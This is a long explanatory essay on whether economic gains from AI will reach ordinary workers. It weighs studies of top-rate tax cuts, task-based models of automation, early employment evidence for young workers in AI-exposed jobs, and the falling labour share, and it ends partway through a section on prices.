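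Jobs that depend on share prices can also disappear when those prices fall. Investors now pay about $40 for each dollar of yearly profit at American companies. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that if share prices fell enough to bring that down to $30, households would lose about $10 trillion and cut their spending by about $200 billion a year, or 0.65% of GDP. Furman estimates that if the building boom and the AI share gains both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after.

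This could happen even if AI kept improving. If competition between developers held down the price of AI, businesses and consumers would gain, but the profits that investors expect might never come. Shareholders would then spend less, and the waiters and builders who depend on that spending would lose work.

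## Jobs and output after tax cuts for top earners

Studies that compare firms miss gains that spread to both groups of firms, as when a growing firm's new employees eat at a nearby diner and the diner hires a waiter. To include these gains, economists compare whole states, cities, countries or periods and count everyone's jobs and pay. These comparisons are less precise, because the United States has millions of firms but only fifty states and a few large tax changes in any decade.

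Three of the four main studies found that changes to top earners' taxes had little or no effect on other people's jobs and pay. The fourth, which uses the longest run of American data, found that other people gained for a few years after a cut, though less than top earners did.

### States with many high earners and states with few

High earners cluster in some states. A taxpayer in Connecticut is about three times as likely as one in Maine to be in the top tenth of the national income distribution, so Congress's 1993 increase in top tax rates took a larger share of Connecticut's income than of Maine's. If raising taxes at the top reduces employment, it should have done so more in Connecticut than in Maine.

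In *Tax Cuts for Whom?*, Zidar (2019) used such differences to study federal tax changes from 1980 to 2007. He measured each change by applying the new rules to people's old incomes. A taxpayer who made $180,000 in 1992 would have owed $50,500 under that year's rules and $54,000 under the 1993 rules, so he counted a tax rise of $3,500. This excluded any changes in what people earned or reported because of the new tax. He also left out tax changes that Congress had made in response to economic conditions.

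A tax cut for the bottom 90% worth 1% of a state's output raised employment by about 3.4% over two years. A tax change of the same size for the top 10% moved employment by only 0.2%. The 95% margin of error was about 3 percentage points either way for the bottom 90% and 1.8 points for the top 10%. If the two kinds of cut had the same effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

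The usual explanation is that poorer households spend more of each extra dollar, but Zidar thinks spending alone cannot account for an effect this large. After tax increases worth 1% of output on the bottom 90%, the share of adults working or looking for work fell by 3.5 percentage points, and full-time workers' hours fell by about 2%. Real wages rose, if anything, which suggests that people were choosing to work less, because wages should have fallen if employers had wanted fewer workers. Tax changes for top earners had no detectable effect on hours or on the number of people working.

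Comparisons between states miss benefits that cross state lines. If an investor in Connecticut puts her tax saving into a factory in Ohio, the factory raises employment in Ohio and makes Connecticut's tax cut look less useful. Zidar also ran the test on national figures, which would include the factory. A tax cut for the top tenth of earners worth 1% of GDP was associated with GDP about 1.1% higher, but the margin of error was about nine percentage points either way, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether such cuts raise or lower GDP.

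He also had to guess where people with incomes above $200,000 lived, because the tax data omit their state. He assumed they lived in the same states as people making slightly less. Few taxpayers had incomes that high in the early years, but they are the group that trickle-down claims are about.

### Cities after the 2013 tax rise

Kindsgrab (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Public Economics*, applied the same idea to the top 1% alone, using the 2013 tax rise, and got a much narrower margin of error. Including new surtaxes and the loss of some deductions, the top 1%'s average tax rate on their last dollar of income rose from 32.2% to 39.7%, while rates for other people changed far less.

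Top earners who keep less of each dollar may work less, and that can lower other people's pay. When a dentist who owns her practice sees fewer patients, her hygienists have less to do. In Kindsgrab's model, the percentage fall in other people's wages in a city is:

fall in wages = S × [ e ÷ (s + e) ] × fall in the net-of-tax share

S is the top 1%'s share of the city's income, e is how strongly top earners cut back when they keep less of what they earn, and s is how easily other people can do top earners' work. The higher s is, the less wages fall.

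The 2013 tax rise lowered the net-of-tax share of the top 1% by about 11%, from 67.8 to 60.3 cents per dollar, and this group received 13.5% of income in the average city. Earlier estimates of e run from 0.3 to 3.5, and of s from 0.6 to 3.1. Depending on which estimates are right, the formula predicts that wages fall by between about 0.1% and more than 1%, so theory alone could not settle how much trickles down.

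Kindsgrab therefore compared wages in 924 cities and towns, which with their surroundings contain about 94% of the continental US population. The top 1% received less than 4% of income in some of them, 19% in Chicago and 30% in New York. Wages in places with many top earners grew in step with wages elsewhere for eight years before the tax rise and for six years after it.

His best estimate is that raising the top rate had no effect on other people's wages. With 95% confidence, each one-point rise lowered those wages by no more than 0.08%, so the whole 7.5-point rise lowered them by at most 0.6%, or $300 a year on a $50,000 salary. He found no loss of jobs in the more exposed places, and no sign of losses among less educated or lower-paid workers.

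This is good evidence about local effects, which probably matter a lot because about 70% of the top 1% own and run small or medium-sized businesses that operate locally or regionally. Executives of the roughly 1,500 biggest listed companies make up less than 1% of the group. But a chief executive or an inventor can affect workers all over the country, and a comparison between cities would miss that. Kindsgrab also points out that new technology spreads slowly, so any loss from less invention would mostly come after the six years he studied.

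### Eighteen countries over fifty years

Hope and Limberg (2020), in *The economic consequences of major tax cuts for the rich*, studied 18 rich countries from 1965 to 2015. They combined seven measures of taxes on high incomes, capital and wealth into one index and picked out the years when it fell unusually far. This gave them 30 major tax cuts, including Ronald Reagan's two and Sweden's in 1991. They then compared each country that cut taxes with countries that had similar tax histories and economic conditions but made no big cut that year.

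Three years after a major cut, the top 1%'s share of pre-tax national income had risen by 0.6 percentage points, and after five years by more than 0.7 points. Output per person and unemployment did not change by a statistically significant amount at any point in the five years. The countries had been on similar paths before the cuts, which makes it less likely that governments cut taxes because the top 1%'s share was already rising.

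In LSE's *Tax cuts for the wealthy only benefit the rich*, David Hope attributes the result to top earners bargaining for more pay at other workers' expense, as Piketty and colleagues did in their own comparison of rich countries.

The figures fit that account, but they would fit almost as well if top earners had produced more. Suppose the top 1% start with 10% of national income, and their share rises to 10.7% after a tax cut purely because they produce more. National income would then be about 0.8% higher, and nobody else would have lost income. A study of 30 tax cuts could easily miss an increase that small, because the countries also had recessions and housing booms. So a rise in the top share without visible growth doesn't show that the gains came at other people's expense.

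### The strongest evidence that others gain

Congress often changes taxes in response to the economy, which can hide the effect of the tax change. In 1968 it added a temporary surcharge to pay for the Vietnam War and cool an overheating economy. In 2001 it cut taxes partly to soften a slowdown. Inflation caused a similar problem in the 1970s, when rising pay pushed people into higher tax brackets. In each case tax rates are higher when incomes are growing faster, so a simple comparison can make tax cuts look useless even if they help.

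In *Marginal Tax Rates and Income* (2018), Mertens and Montiel Olea tried to remove this problem from American data for 1946 to 2012. They started from Christina and David Romer's research, which used historical records to establish why Congress made each tax change. They kept only changes meant to raise long-run growth or reduce an inherited deficit, and dropped any that took a year or more to come into force, so that people had little time to act in advance. That left fifteen reforms, eight of which changed marginal rates, with six cuts and two increases. The sample includes the 1964 and 1986 cuts but leaves out most of the 1981 act, because its cuts were phased in.

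They then forecast income, output, unemployment and other measures from the previous two years' figures, and used the reforms to estimate how far an unexpected tax change moved each one from its forecast. When people on average kept 1% more of each extra dollar, their reported income rose about 1.2% the next year. That is about three times the top of Saez and colleagues' preferred range, though the margin of error is wide, at 0.45% to 1.93% in one version of the estimate. Output was almost 0.8% higher after two years, and unemployment was about 0.4 percentage points lower after one. Relabelling income cannot create jobs, so at least part of the response was real. The wages of the bottom 90% also rose, and few of those workers can relabel their pay.

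Mertens and Montiel Olea then simulated a tax cut for the top 1% alone and another for everyone else. The table shows the largest effect they estimated when that group keeps 1% more of each extra dollar it earns.

| Effect on | Cut for the top 1% only | Cut for the other 99% only |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes of the top 1% | up 1.6% | unclear |
| Incomes of the other 99% | up 0.4% | up 2.1%, after three or four years |
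| Output (GDP) | up 0.3% | up 1.6%, after three years |
| Unemployment rate | down 0.17 points | down 0.53 points |

Here the gains at the top trickled down to other people, whose incomes rose within two years, probably in large part because more of them had jobs. If the rich had only reported their income differently or bargained for a larger share, everyone else's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen. The top 1%'s incomes rose almost four times as much as other people's, so pre-tax inequality increased.

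The cut for the other 99% had larger effects, but they took longer to appear. That cut would also cost far more revenue because it covers most of the country's income, so its larger effects do not mean more growth per dollar of tax cut.

This is the best evidence for trickle-down from top-rate cuts. Leaving out particular reforms, using other years or allowing for changes in corporate tax usually left the overall elasticity at about 1 or higher. But the evidence rests on eight tax changes, and without the 1964 cut, the estimate for the bottom 90% drops from 0.98 to 0.51. The gain in output from a cut for the top 1% is also only borderline statistically significant.

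Later laws, expiry dates and inflation typically undid the tax changes within five or six years, so some people may simply have hurried to earn more while rates were low. The Romers also studied tax changes between the two world wars and found an elasticity of only about 0.2 for top incomes. Mertens and Montiel Olea do not know why the two results differ so much.

Their data end in 2012, so the 2013 tax rise can be used to test their results. It lowered the top 1%'s net-of-tax share by 11%. If the effects grow in proportion to the tax change, that should have left other people's incomes nearly 5% lower than they would otherwise have been, and unemployment almost 2 points higher. Unemployment kept falling, although the recovery from the financial crisis could have hidden some harm.

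Kindsgrab's results are harder to reconcile with a 5% loss of income. He can rule out local wage losses above 0.6% and found no job losses in the exposed places. To fit those results, a 5% loss would have had to fall almost equally on cities with many top earners and cities with few, which is unlikely when most top earners run local businesses. Some of the earlier cuts may well have helped other people, but the figures look too large to apply to every change in the top rate.

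### Why the studies disagree

Estimates depend heavily on which tax changes a study counts. In a simple comparison of tax rates and incomes for the bottom 90%, Mertens and Montiel Olea found an elasticity of −0.52, which would imply that tax cuts lower incomes. Allowing for the recent state of the economy raised it to about zero. Counting only changes in tax law, not those caused by inflation, raised it to 0.36. Counting only reforms that Congress did not make in response to current events raised it to 0.79. These choices largely explain why they found bigger effects than earlier national studies did.

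It doesn't explain their disagreement with Zidar, who also relied on the Romers' classification. One difference is that he compared states, which cancels out anything that helps every state equally. He also measured tax cuts in dollars, while they measured the tax rate on the last dollar earned. The 1986 act sharply lowered top rates but recovered revenue by closing tax shelters, so it was a very large cut by their measure and probably a much smaller one by his.

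Mertens and Montiel Olea tested this difference by separating tax changes that raised the reward for earning another dollar from those that only left people with more money. They found that incomes rose after the first kind but not after the second, such as a larger tax credit.

In the simulated cut for the top 1%, other people's incomes rose most in the year after the cut and then the gain faded, so a study that measures only the fifth year could miss it. But Hope and Limberg found no significant growth in the earlier years either, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. Chance could also account for some of the gap between the studies' results, because one covers only eight reforms and another 30.

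### What "no significant effect" can hide

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. An insignificant result may mean the true effect is tiny or that the data are too noisy to reveal a large one. The margin of error shows which is more likely.

Zidar's margin of error for the top 10% of earners is wide enough to include a 1.5% gain in employment from a tax cut worth 1% of output. In 2011 such a cut would have cost about $150 billion, and 1.5% of employment was about 2 million jobs, so each job would have cost roughly $71,000. His main estimate for the bottom 90% implies a cost of about $31,500 a job. His results therefore suggest that tax cuts for the top 10% are a worse way to create jobs, but they don't rule out that such cuts create some.

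Kindsgrab's estimate of zero is much more informative, because its margin of error excludes any large effect on wages within a city. The national figures are the least informative, since they are consistent with either a strong boost or serious harm.

Effects that take longer than five or six years to appear are even harder to detect. If chance alone made growth in two similar countries differ by 2 percentage points in a typical year, some of those differences would cancel over time, but the countries' output would still typically be about 6% apart after ten years. A tax cut would need a very large effect to stand out against that gap, and by then the government has usually changed the tax again.

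Slow effects are still plausible, and none of these four studies can rule them out. A lower tax rate might persuade a student to train as a surgeon, or an engineer to start a company that hires hundreds of people fifteen years later. It might also do slow harm by drawing good managers into jobs where bargaining pays better.

### Is AI's effect big enough to compare?

The size of the change is one reason to doubt that these results carry over to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast, given their own views of AI progress, was US economic growth of about 2.5% a year, while government and private forecasts were mostly closer to 2%.

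The survey also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that case the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year. One extra percentage point of annual growth adds about 5% to output in five years and 25% by 2050. Even by Mertens and Montiel Olea's figures, a cut in the top rate from 39.6% to 35%, like the one in the early 2000s, would raise output by a little over 2% for a few years.

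The economists gave the fast scenario only a 14% chance, but they answered before most of the progress of 2026, and some might now put it higher. They were also very unsure how such progress would affect growth. Their 80% confidence ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

If AI adds only half a point a year to growth, output would be about 1% higher after two years, an effect too small for Zidar's national test to have detected. If the fast scenario comes true, the change will be much bigger than any that the tax studies measured. Zidar has warned against stretching his own results that far, comparing it to predicting the damage from a Category 5 hurricane after seeing only Categories 1 and 2, according to The Journalist's Resource.

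Gains from AI differ from tax cuts in cause as well as size. The most favourable tax study found that people earned more when they kept more of each extra dollar, not when they simply had more money. A rise in the value of AI shares mostly gives existing owners more money, without raising what a dentist or a plumber keeps from taking on another customer. The hope of such a gain may have drawn people into building AI, which is a reason to expect more AI but little evidence of what owners will do for other workers once they are rich. The tax evidence therefore gives less support to the idea that AI's gains will spread than its headline figures suggest.

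### How long workers might have to wait

The four studies follow the economy for two to six years after a tax change. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades after they came into wide use to raise productivity. Wages can rise sooner if employers are short of workers, but they seldom outpace productivity for long. A five-year study of electricity might therefore have found no benefit to workers.

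If AI follows that pattern, we should expect weak wage growth in 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared, whether or not its gains eventually spread. A lack of early gains is therefore poor evidence that they will never come, though a worker of 50 may retire before they do. AI could spread faster than electricity did, because firms can start using software without rebuilding their factories. The economists who forecast the most growth expected AI to bring major scientific advances before 2030. Others in the survey expected shortages of power and chips, and the time businesses need to change how they work, to slow it down.

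The survey's forecasts differ most from the tax record on jobs. Mertens and Montiel Olea found that output rose and unemployment fell after tax cuts. In the survey's fast scenario, output grows faster, but the share of American adults working or looking for work drops from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The economists attributed about half of that drop, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050.

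The tax studies probably understate how much AI could add to output, because no tax cut has changed what the economy can produce by as much as AI could. They also probably overstate how much AI would help workers, because in those studies more output came with more jobs, which may not happen with AI.

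## Whether capital that can do the work raises wages

The usual case for cutting taxes on capital is that firms will buy more equipment, workers with better equipment will produce more, and employers will have to pay more to hire them. A builder with an excavator digs more in a day than one with a shovel, and usually earns more too. The argument doesn't depend on owners being generous or rich people spending freely.

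An excavator still needs an operator, but an AI system that answers customers' questions may replace the person who used to answer them. In that case, more capital could reduce demand for labour. The effect on wages would then depend on how much output grows and how much of it still goes to workers.

### What the 2017 tax cut was supposed to add to pay

Auerbach (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Corporate Tax Cuts*, used the usual reasoning to estimate how much workers would gain from the 2017 act. Many forecasters expected the act to raise GDP by about 0.6%. Auerbach assumed that workers would keep the same share of national income, so their total pay would also rise by 0.6%, or $62.5 billion a year. That is about $500 for each of 125 million American households. Congress's forecasters expected the cut in the corporate rate to cost $130.5 billion in 2020. Workers would therefore gain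 about 48 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, compared with the roughly 25 cents that analysts commonly assume.

Raises vary widely around the $500 average, because 0.6% of a surgeon's pay is far more than 0.6% of a cashier's. Risch divided the same total in proportion to each group's share of the country's labour income. He then divided the other $68 billion of lost revenue among the owners of company shares.

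| Households by income | Extra pay per year | Extra pay plus owners' gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $181 | $222 |
| 50th to 90th percentile | about $630 | $831 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $1,272 | $2,819 |
| Top 1% | $4,304 | $34,686 |

Even if the tax cut worked as intended, higher pay would bring a household in the bottom half about $3.50 a week. A later study, which the Cato Institute summarised, projects a long-run raise of $750 a year per full-time worker, after an 8% to 14% increase in corporate investment. Both figures are projections. Kennedy and colleagues examined payroll records for the first two years and found no raise for the typical employee.

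### Capital that workers use and capital that replaces them

Auerbach's key assumption is that workers keep the same share of income as capital grows. Historically that has been a reasonable guess, because most capital has been of little use without people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few workers to use them, while each worker's labor becomes more valuable. As owners accumulate capital, they therefore earn less on each unit of it, and wages rise. Trammell expects advanced AI and robots to weaken this effect.

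Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital. It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

Suppose a firm spends $60 of every $100 on workers and $40 on machines, and the price of machines halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the firm uses twice as many machines per worker, so it still divides its spending 60 to 40. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 41% more machines per worker, and the workers' share rises to 68%. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as many machines per worker, and the workers' share drops to 43%.

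Auerbach's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1. Most estimates are lower, including the 0.8 that *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019) uses for American industries, so for ordinary equipment his calculation may slightly understate workers' gains. But those estimates come from decades in which machines could do only some kinds of work, and AI could change the elasticity.

### Splitting jobs into tasks

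Acemoglu and Restrepo think a single elasticity misses the main way automation affects workers, so they start from tasks. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, and a firm can give each of these to people or to capital. By automation they mean moving a task from people to capital, which is different from making an already automated task cheaper, as a better loom does.

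Automation has two effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers it because machines take over work that people used to do. The productivity effect raises it because firms can produce more cheaply, sell more and hire people for the tasks that machines can't do. Either effect can be larger, so automation can raise or lower wages.

The two effects can be combined in one formula. A firm's or country's total wage bill is its output multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers. Dividing both sides by the number of workers gives:

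average wage = labour share × output per worker

If output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is $60,000. Automation that lowers the labour share to 54% without changing output would cut the average wage to $54,000. Output per worker would then have to rise by more than 11%, to about $111,100, to bring the average wage back to $60,000. At the American productivity growth rate from 1987 to 2017, about 1.5% a year, that would take roughly seven years.

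How much productivity rises depends on how much cheaper the machines are. In the simplest version of the model, with an elasticity of 1, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. A fall from 60% to 54% means machines have taken over six tasks in every hundred. If they do those tasks at half the old cost, output per worker rises by only about 4%, and the average wage falls by about 6%. If the total amount of capital doesn't change, the machines have to do the tasks for roughly a sixth of the old cost to keep the average wage unchanged.

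Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly better or cheaper than people "so-so technologies", and give automated customer service as an example. Workers lose those tasks, and the firm saves too little to create much other work. A technology that is far cheaper than people does more for the average wage. If an AI developer charges $50 for a translation that used to cost $1,000, the price is well past the one-sixth mark, but the translator's own pay can collapse while the average rises.

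The example also keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes capital more profitable, so firms add more of it, and output per worker rises further. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh 2024) therefore describes wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there is always enough complex work that machines can't yet do, wages may rise forever. AI companies are accumulating capital quickly, but in this model more data centres help workers only while some tasks still need people.

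### Old tasks lost and new tasks created

Automation has gone on for two centuries without driving wages to zero, partly because new technology also creates work for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Computers took over much filing and arithmetic, but people had to write the software, run the databases and protect them from intruders. In their model, new tasks like these raise both productivity and the labour share, so they always raise demand for labour.

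American farming shows how large the offsetting forces can be. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped cut the labour share in agriculture from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still rose because production moved from farms to factories, where workers received a larger share. That share also grew, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as industry created new jobs for machinists, engineers and clerks.

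For later periods, Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how much each force raised or lowered the country's total pay per head.

| Average yearly change | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Effect of productivity growth | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Effect of tasks lost to machines | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Effect of new tasks for people | +0.47% | +0.35% |

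In the first period, new tasks almost exactly offset the lost ones, and pay kept pace with productivity. In the second, they offset only half of the losses. Over thirty years the shortfall lowered the demand for labour by about 10%, and productivity also grew more slowly.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these estimates from labour shares rather than counting tasks. They took the changes in each industry's labour share that relative prices could not explain, and attributed the falls to automation and the rises to new tasks. That works if markets are competitive. If companies gained power over their customers or unions lost power over employers, the labour share would also fall, and the estimates would wrongly include that fall as automation.

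According to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, MIT economist David Autor and his colleagues found that new occupations added to employment growth in earlier waves of technology, especially when inventions helped workers do their jobs instead of automating those jobs. This is a reason to watch how firms use AI as well as how capable it is.

Autor has also argued that a falling labour share can raise wages. Without any machines, people would receive all the income but still be poor, because they would produce so little. If machines did everything, people would receive no pay at all. Wages must therefore be highest at some labour share in between. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which he co-wrote, estimates that the share is still above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, so further automation should raise wages. It attributes 16% of American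 real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the fall in the labour share.

This is compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's results, because automation can raise wages even if they lag behind productivity. But an average over 65 years of tractors, assembly lines and computers is not a safe guide to a technology that may take over many tasks at once. New tasks would have to appear much faster than before to make up for the lost ones, and AI might learn to do the new ones too.

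### Wages if machines can do nearly everything

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what economic models predict if AI and robots can do almost all work. Trammell and Korinek expect economic growth to speed up dramatically and the labour share to fall towards zero, because machines could build more machines without needing more people. Wages are much harder to predict, since they depend on a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total.

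Suppose robots and people are perfect substitutes, and robots produce $40 of output while people produce $60. If the number of robots grows tenfold, total output rises to $460. People's share falls from 60% to 13%, but they still earn $60. If robots are even slightly different from people, wages rise, because each does what it is relatively better at. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with different skills may lower pay in the occupations where they are strongest, but they raise the total pay of the people already in the country.

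Wages can also fall, mainly because robots compete with people for equipment. Nurses produce more with scanners, computers and electricity, and robots need many of the same things. If investors earn more by building robots, they put less into the tools that make human workers productive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, where equipment accounts for a third of the cost of work that people do, wages rise only if human work improves more than half as fast as robots do. Technology has made workers about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, robots that improved by more than 4% a year would push wages down.

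The outlook for wages is also worse if production needs land or minerals in limited supply. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, but a growing stock of machines would compete with people for these resources.

Some customers might prefer people even after full automation. Korinek suggests this could happen in childcare, sport, religious services and the supervision of AI systems. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after cars and motorboats replaced them for most purposes. The theory can't predict how much people would pay for human services.

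ITIF dismisses the idea that AI will do all jobs, citing plumbing, nursing, teaching kindergarten and burying the dead as examples of work that robots won't take over. It expects the jobs that do disappear to be replaced as households spend what they save from lower prices. It also argues that losing half of all highly paid jobs, such as those of lawyers and consultants, would reduce inequality, because ordinary people would pay less for those services and fewer people would earn very high incomes.

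The money households save creates jobs if they spend it on things that people make, as happened when farm machinery pushed production towards factories. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that such shifts between industries added very little to the demand for labour after 1987, because the growing service industries paid workers about the same share of income as the manufacturing they replaced. The lawyers would also need other jobs, and if many of them trained as nurses or plumbers, pay in those occupations could fall. ITIF may be right that wages would become more equal among workers, but the gap between workers and the owners of the machines could still grow.

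Much depends on how far AI advances in the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030, with modest, substantial and extreme change. In all three, AI takes over a growing share of office work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI makes the economy grow less than half a percentage point faster by 2030, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points higher. The study's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of the AI industry.

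### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of displacement so far concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at the same firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could help with or do.

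Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so AI has not caused widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers in the more exposed occupations now have 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had kept pace with that in the less exposed ones, up from 15% fewer in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

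Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Employment fell where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where they use it mainly to help with the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI can more easily replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge gained through practice. Base pay has hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

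This fits the task model well, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as proof that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is smaller in national surveys. They add in a summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that estimates controlling for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method.

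Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Brookings describes a study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag that found unemployment rose less among workers in exposed occupations. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and attributed the fall to rising interest rates. That explanation has weakened because the gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

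### What happened where people used AI

Exposure rankings show which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use in Denmark. With the national statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had adopted AI chatbots with those who had not.

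Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the study found no effect on average earnings or hours and could rule out any larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said they had become much more productive. But 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. That share was about 17% where employers promoted AI use. These are early signs of the reinstatement effect, but they are too small so far to change average pay.

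Chatbot users were more likely to switch occupations, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. People who switch jobs for any reason often get a raise, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard found fewer young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This seriously challenges the idea that AI caused the decline, but it is not conclusive, because a comparison between employers misses the harm AI does to firms that don't use it. A translation agency that loses its customers to a chatbot, for example, may stop hiring graduates without buying any AI itself. The data also end in December 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

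Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, tried to capture such wider effects by studying whole industries, using records that cover nearly all American employers. They measured each industry's exposure to AI in each state before the pandemic, based on the occupations it employed, and compared changes through 2024 in more and less exposed industries.

In an article about the research, Makridis and Johnston report that being one standard deviation more exposed to AI, roughly the difference between an average industry and one in the top sixth, raised output by about 10%, employment by 3.9% and the total wage bill by 4.8%. Jobs grew where AI needs human collaboration, but where it can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell slightly.

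Workers receive about 60% of output in these industries, so a 4.8% rise in total pay gave them about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. They would have received 60 cents if the labour share had stayed the same. These figures also fit the wage formula. Output per worker rose by about 5.9% and the labour share fell from 60% to about 57%, so the average wage rose by about 0.9%. Makridis and Johnston say that the labour share fell by five percentage points, but their numbers imply about three.

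The 29-cent figure is less certain than it looks. The paper's abstract gives the rise in output as 7%, not 10%, which would raise workers' share to about 41 cents if the wage bill rose by the same amount. The gains also began in 2021, when few firms used the tools that Johnston and Makridis credit, such as early AI assistants for programmers. Such a large, early effect may partly reflect something else, such as the pandemic boom in work that people could do from home. The study controls for national trends in each industry and for conditions in each state, but not for everything that made one state's software industry grow faster than another's.

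Makridis and Johnston object that Denmark is a poor guide to American pay, because collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers but only about 12% of Americans. Humlum and Vestergaard had anticipated this objection. They note that most workers in the 11 occupations they studied negotiate pay with their employer every year, and they found no effect even in the occupations with the most flexible pay. The two studies' wage results are close, since a 1% raise in exposed American industries would be too small for the Danish study to rule out.

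### The falling labour share

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the labour share of the whole American economy was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Output grew by 1.7%, while hours worked grew by only 0.3%. Pay rose by 2.6%, matching inflation or perhaps falling slightly short of it. Profit margins were the highest on record.

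Much of this has little to do with AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind it to a decade of ordinary automation and investment, and to tighter cost control after firms hired too many people in the pandemic. Employees' pay was already falling as a share of national income in the decades after 1980, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of lost tasks end in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Johnston and Makridis's results suggest that AI has begun to push the share down further in exposed industries, but the national figure doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

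Daco also points to the 1990s, when a few large firms captured most of the early gains from computers and the internet. Cheaper software then spread through the economy, and wages rose. He sees no guarantee that AI will repeat this, and he doesn't think 50% is a floor for the labour share.

### How AI compares with the equipment that tax cuts paid for

The tax evidence probably overstates how much of each gain from AI would go to workers. Kennedy and colleagues found that after the 2017 act, sales at the firms with the bigger tax cut rose by 2.7% and their payrolls by 2.0%, so pay grew about three quarters as fast as sales. In Johnston and Makridis's exposed industries, pay grew only about half as fast as output. The measures differ, and some of the equipment firms bought after 2017 surely replaced workers too. But the gap is in the direction the task model predicts for capital that can do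 the work itself.

If workers receive 29 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, the 0.6% rise in GDP that Auerbach expected from the tax act is worth about $240 a year to the average household instead of $500, and about $87 to one in the bottom half. AI would have to raise output twice as much, by about 1.2%, to give the average household $500. It may well do that, since it could add far more to output than any tax cut has. The young people whom firms are no longer hiring would have to wait for new kinds of work before they shared in the gains.

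## What tax cuts and new technologies do to prices

A worker whose pay stays the same is better off if the things she buys get cheaper. Microsoft's Suleyman expects AI to help people in this way. According to Lichtenberg, Suleyman compares AI to the phone, which billions of people on ordinary incomes now own.

AI compares more favorably with top-rate tax cuts on prices than on anything else. A technology that lowers a business owner's costs gives her a reason to charge less, while a cut in her personal tax gives her little reason to. The main studies of top-rate cuts did not measure prices.

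### The bakery and the oven

Suppose a bakery sells 1,000 loaves a day at $4, and each loaf costs $3 to make. If the owner cut the price to $3.90, she would sell 1,080 loaves, but her daily profit would fall from $1,000 to $972. At a personal tax rate of 39.6%, she keeps $604 if she charges $4 and $587 if she charges $3.90. At 35%, she keeps $650 if she charges $4 and $632 if she charges $3.90. The tax cut raises her income, but at either rate she earns more by charging $4.

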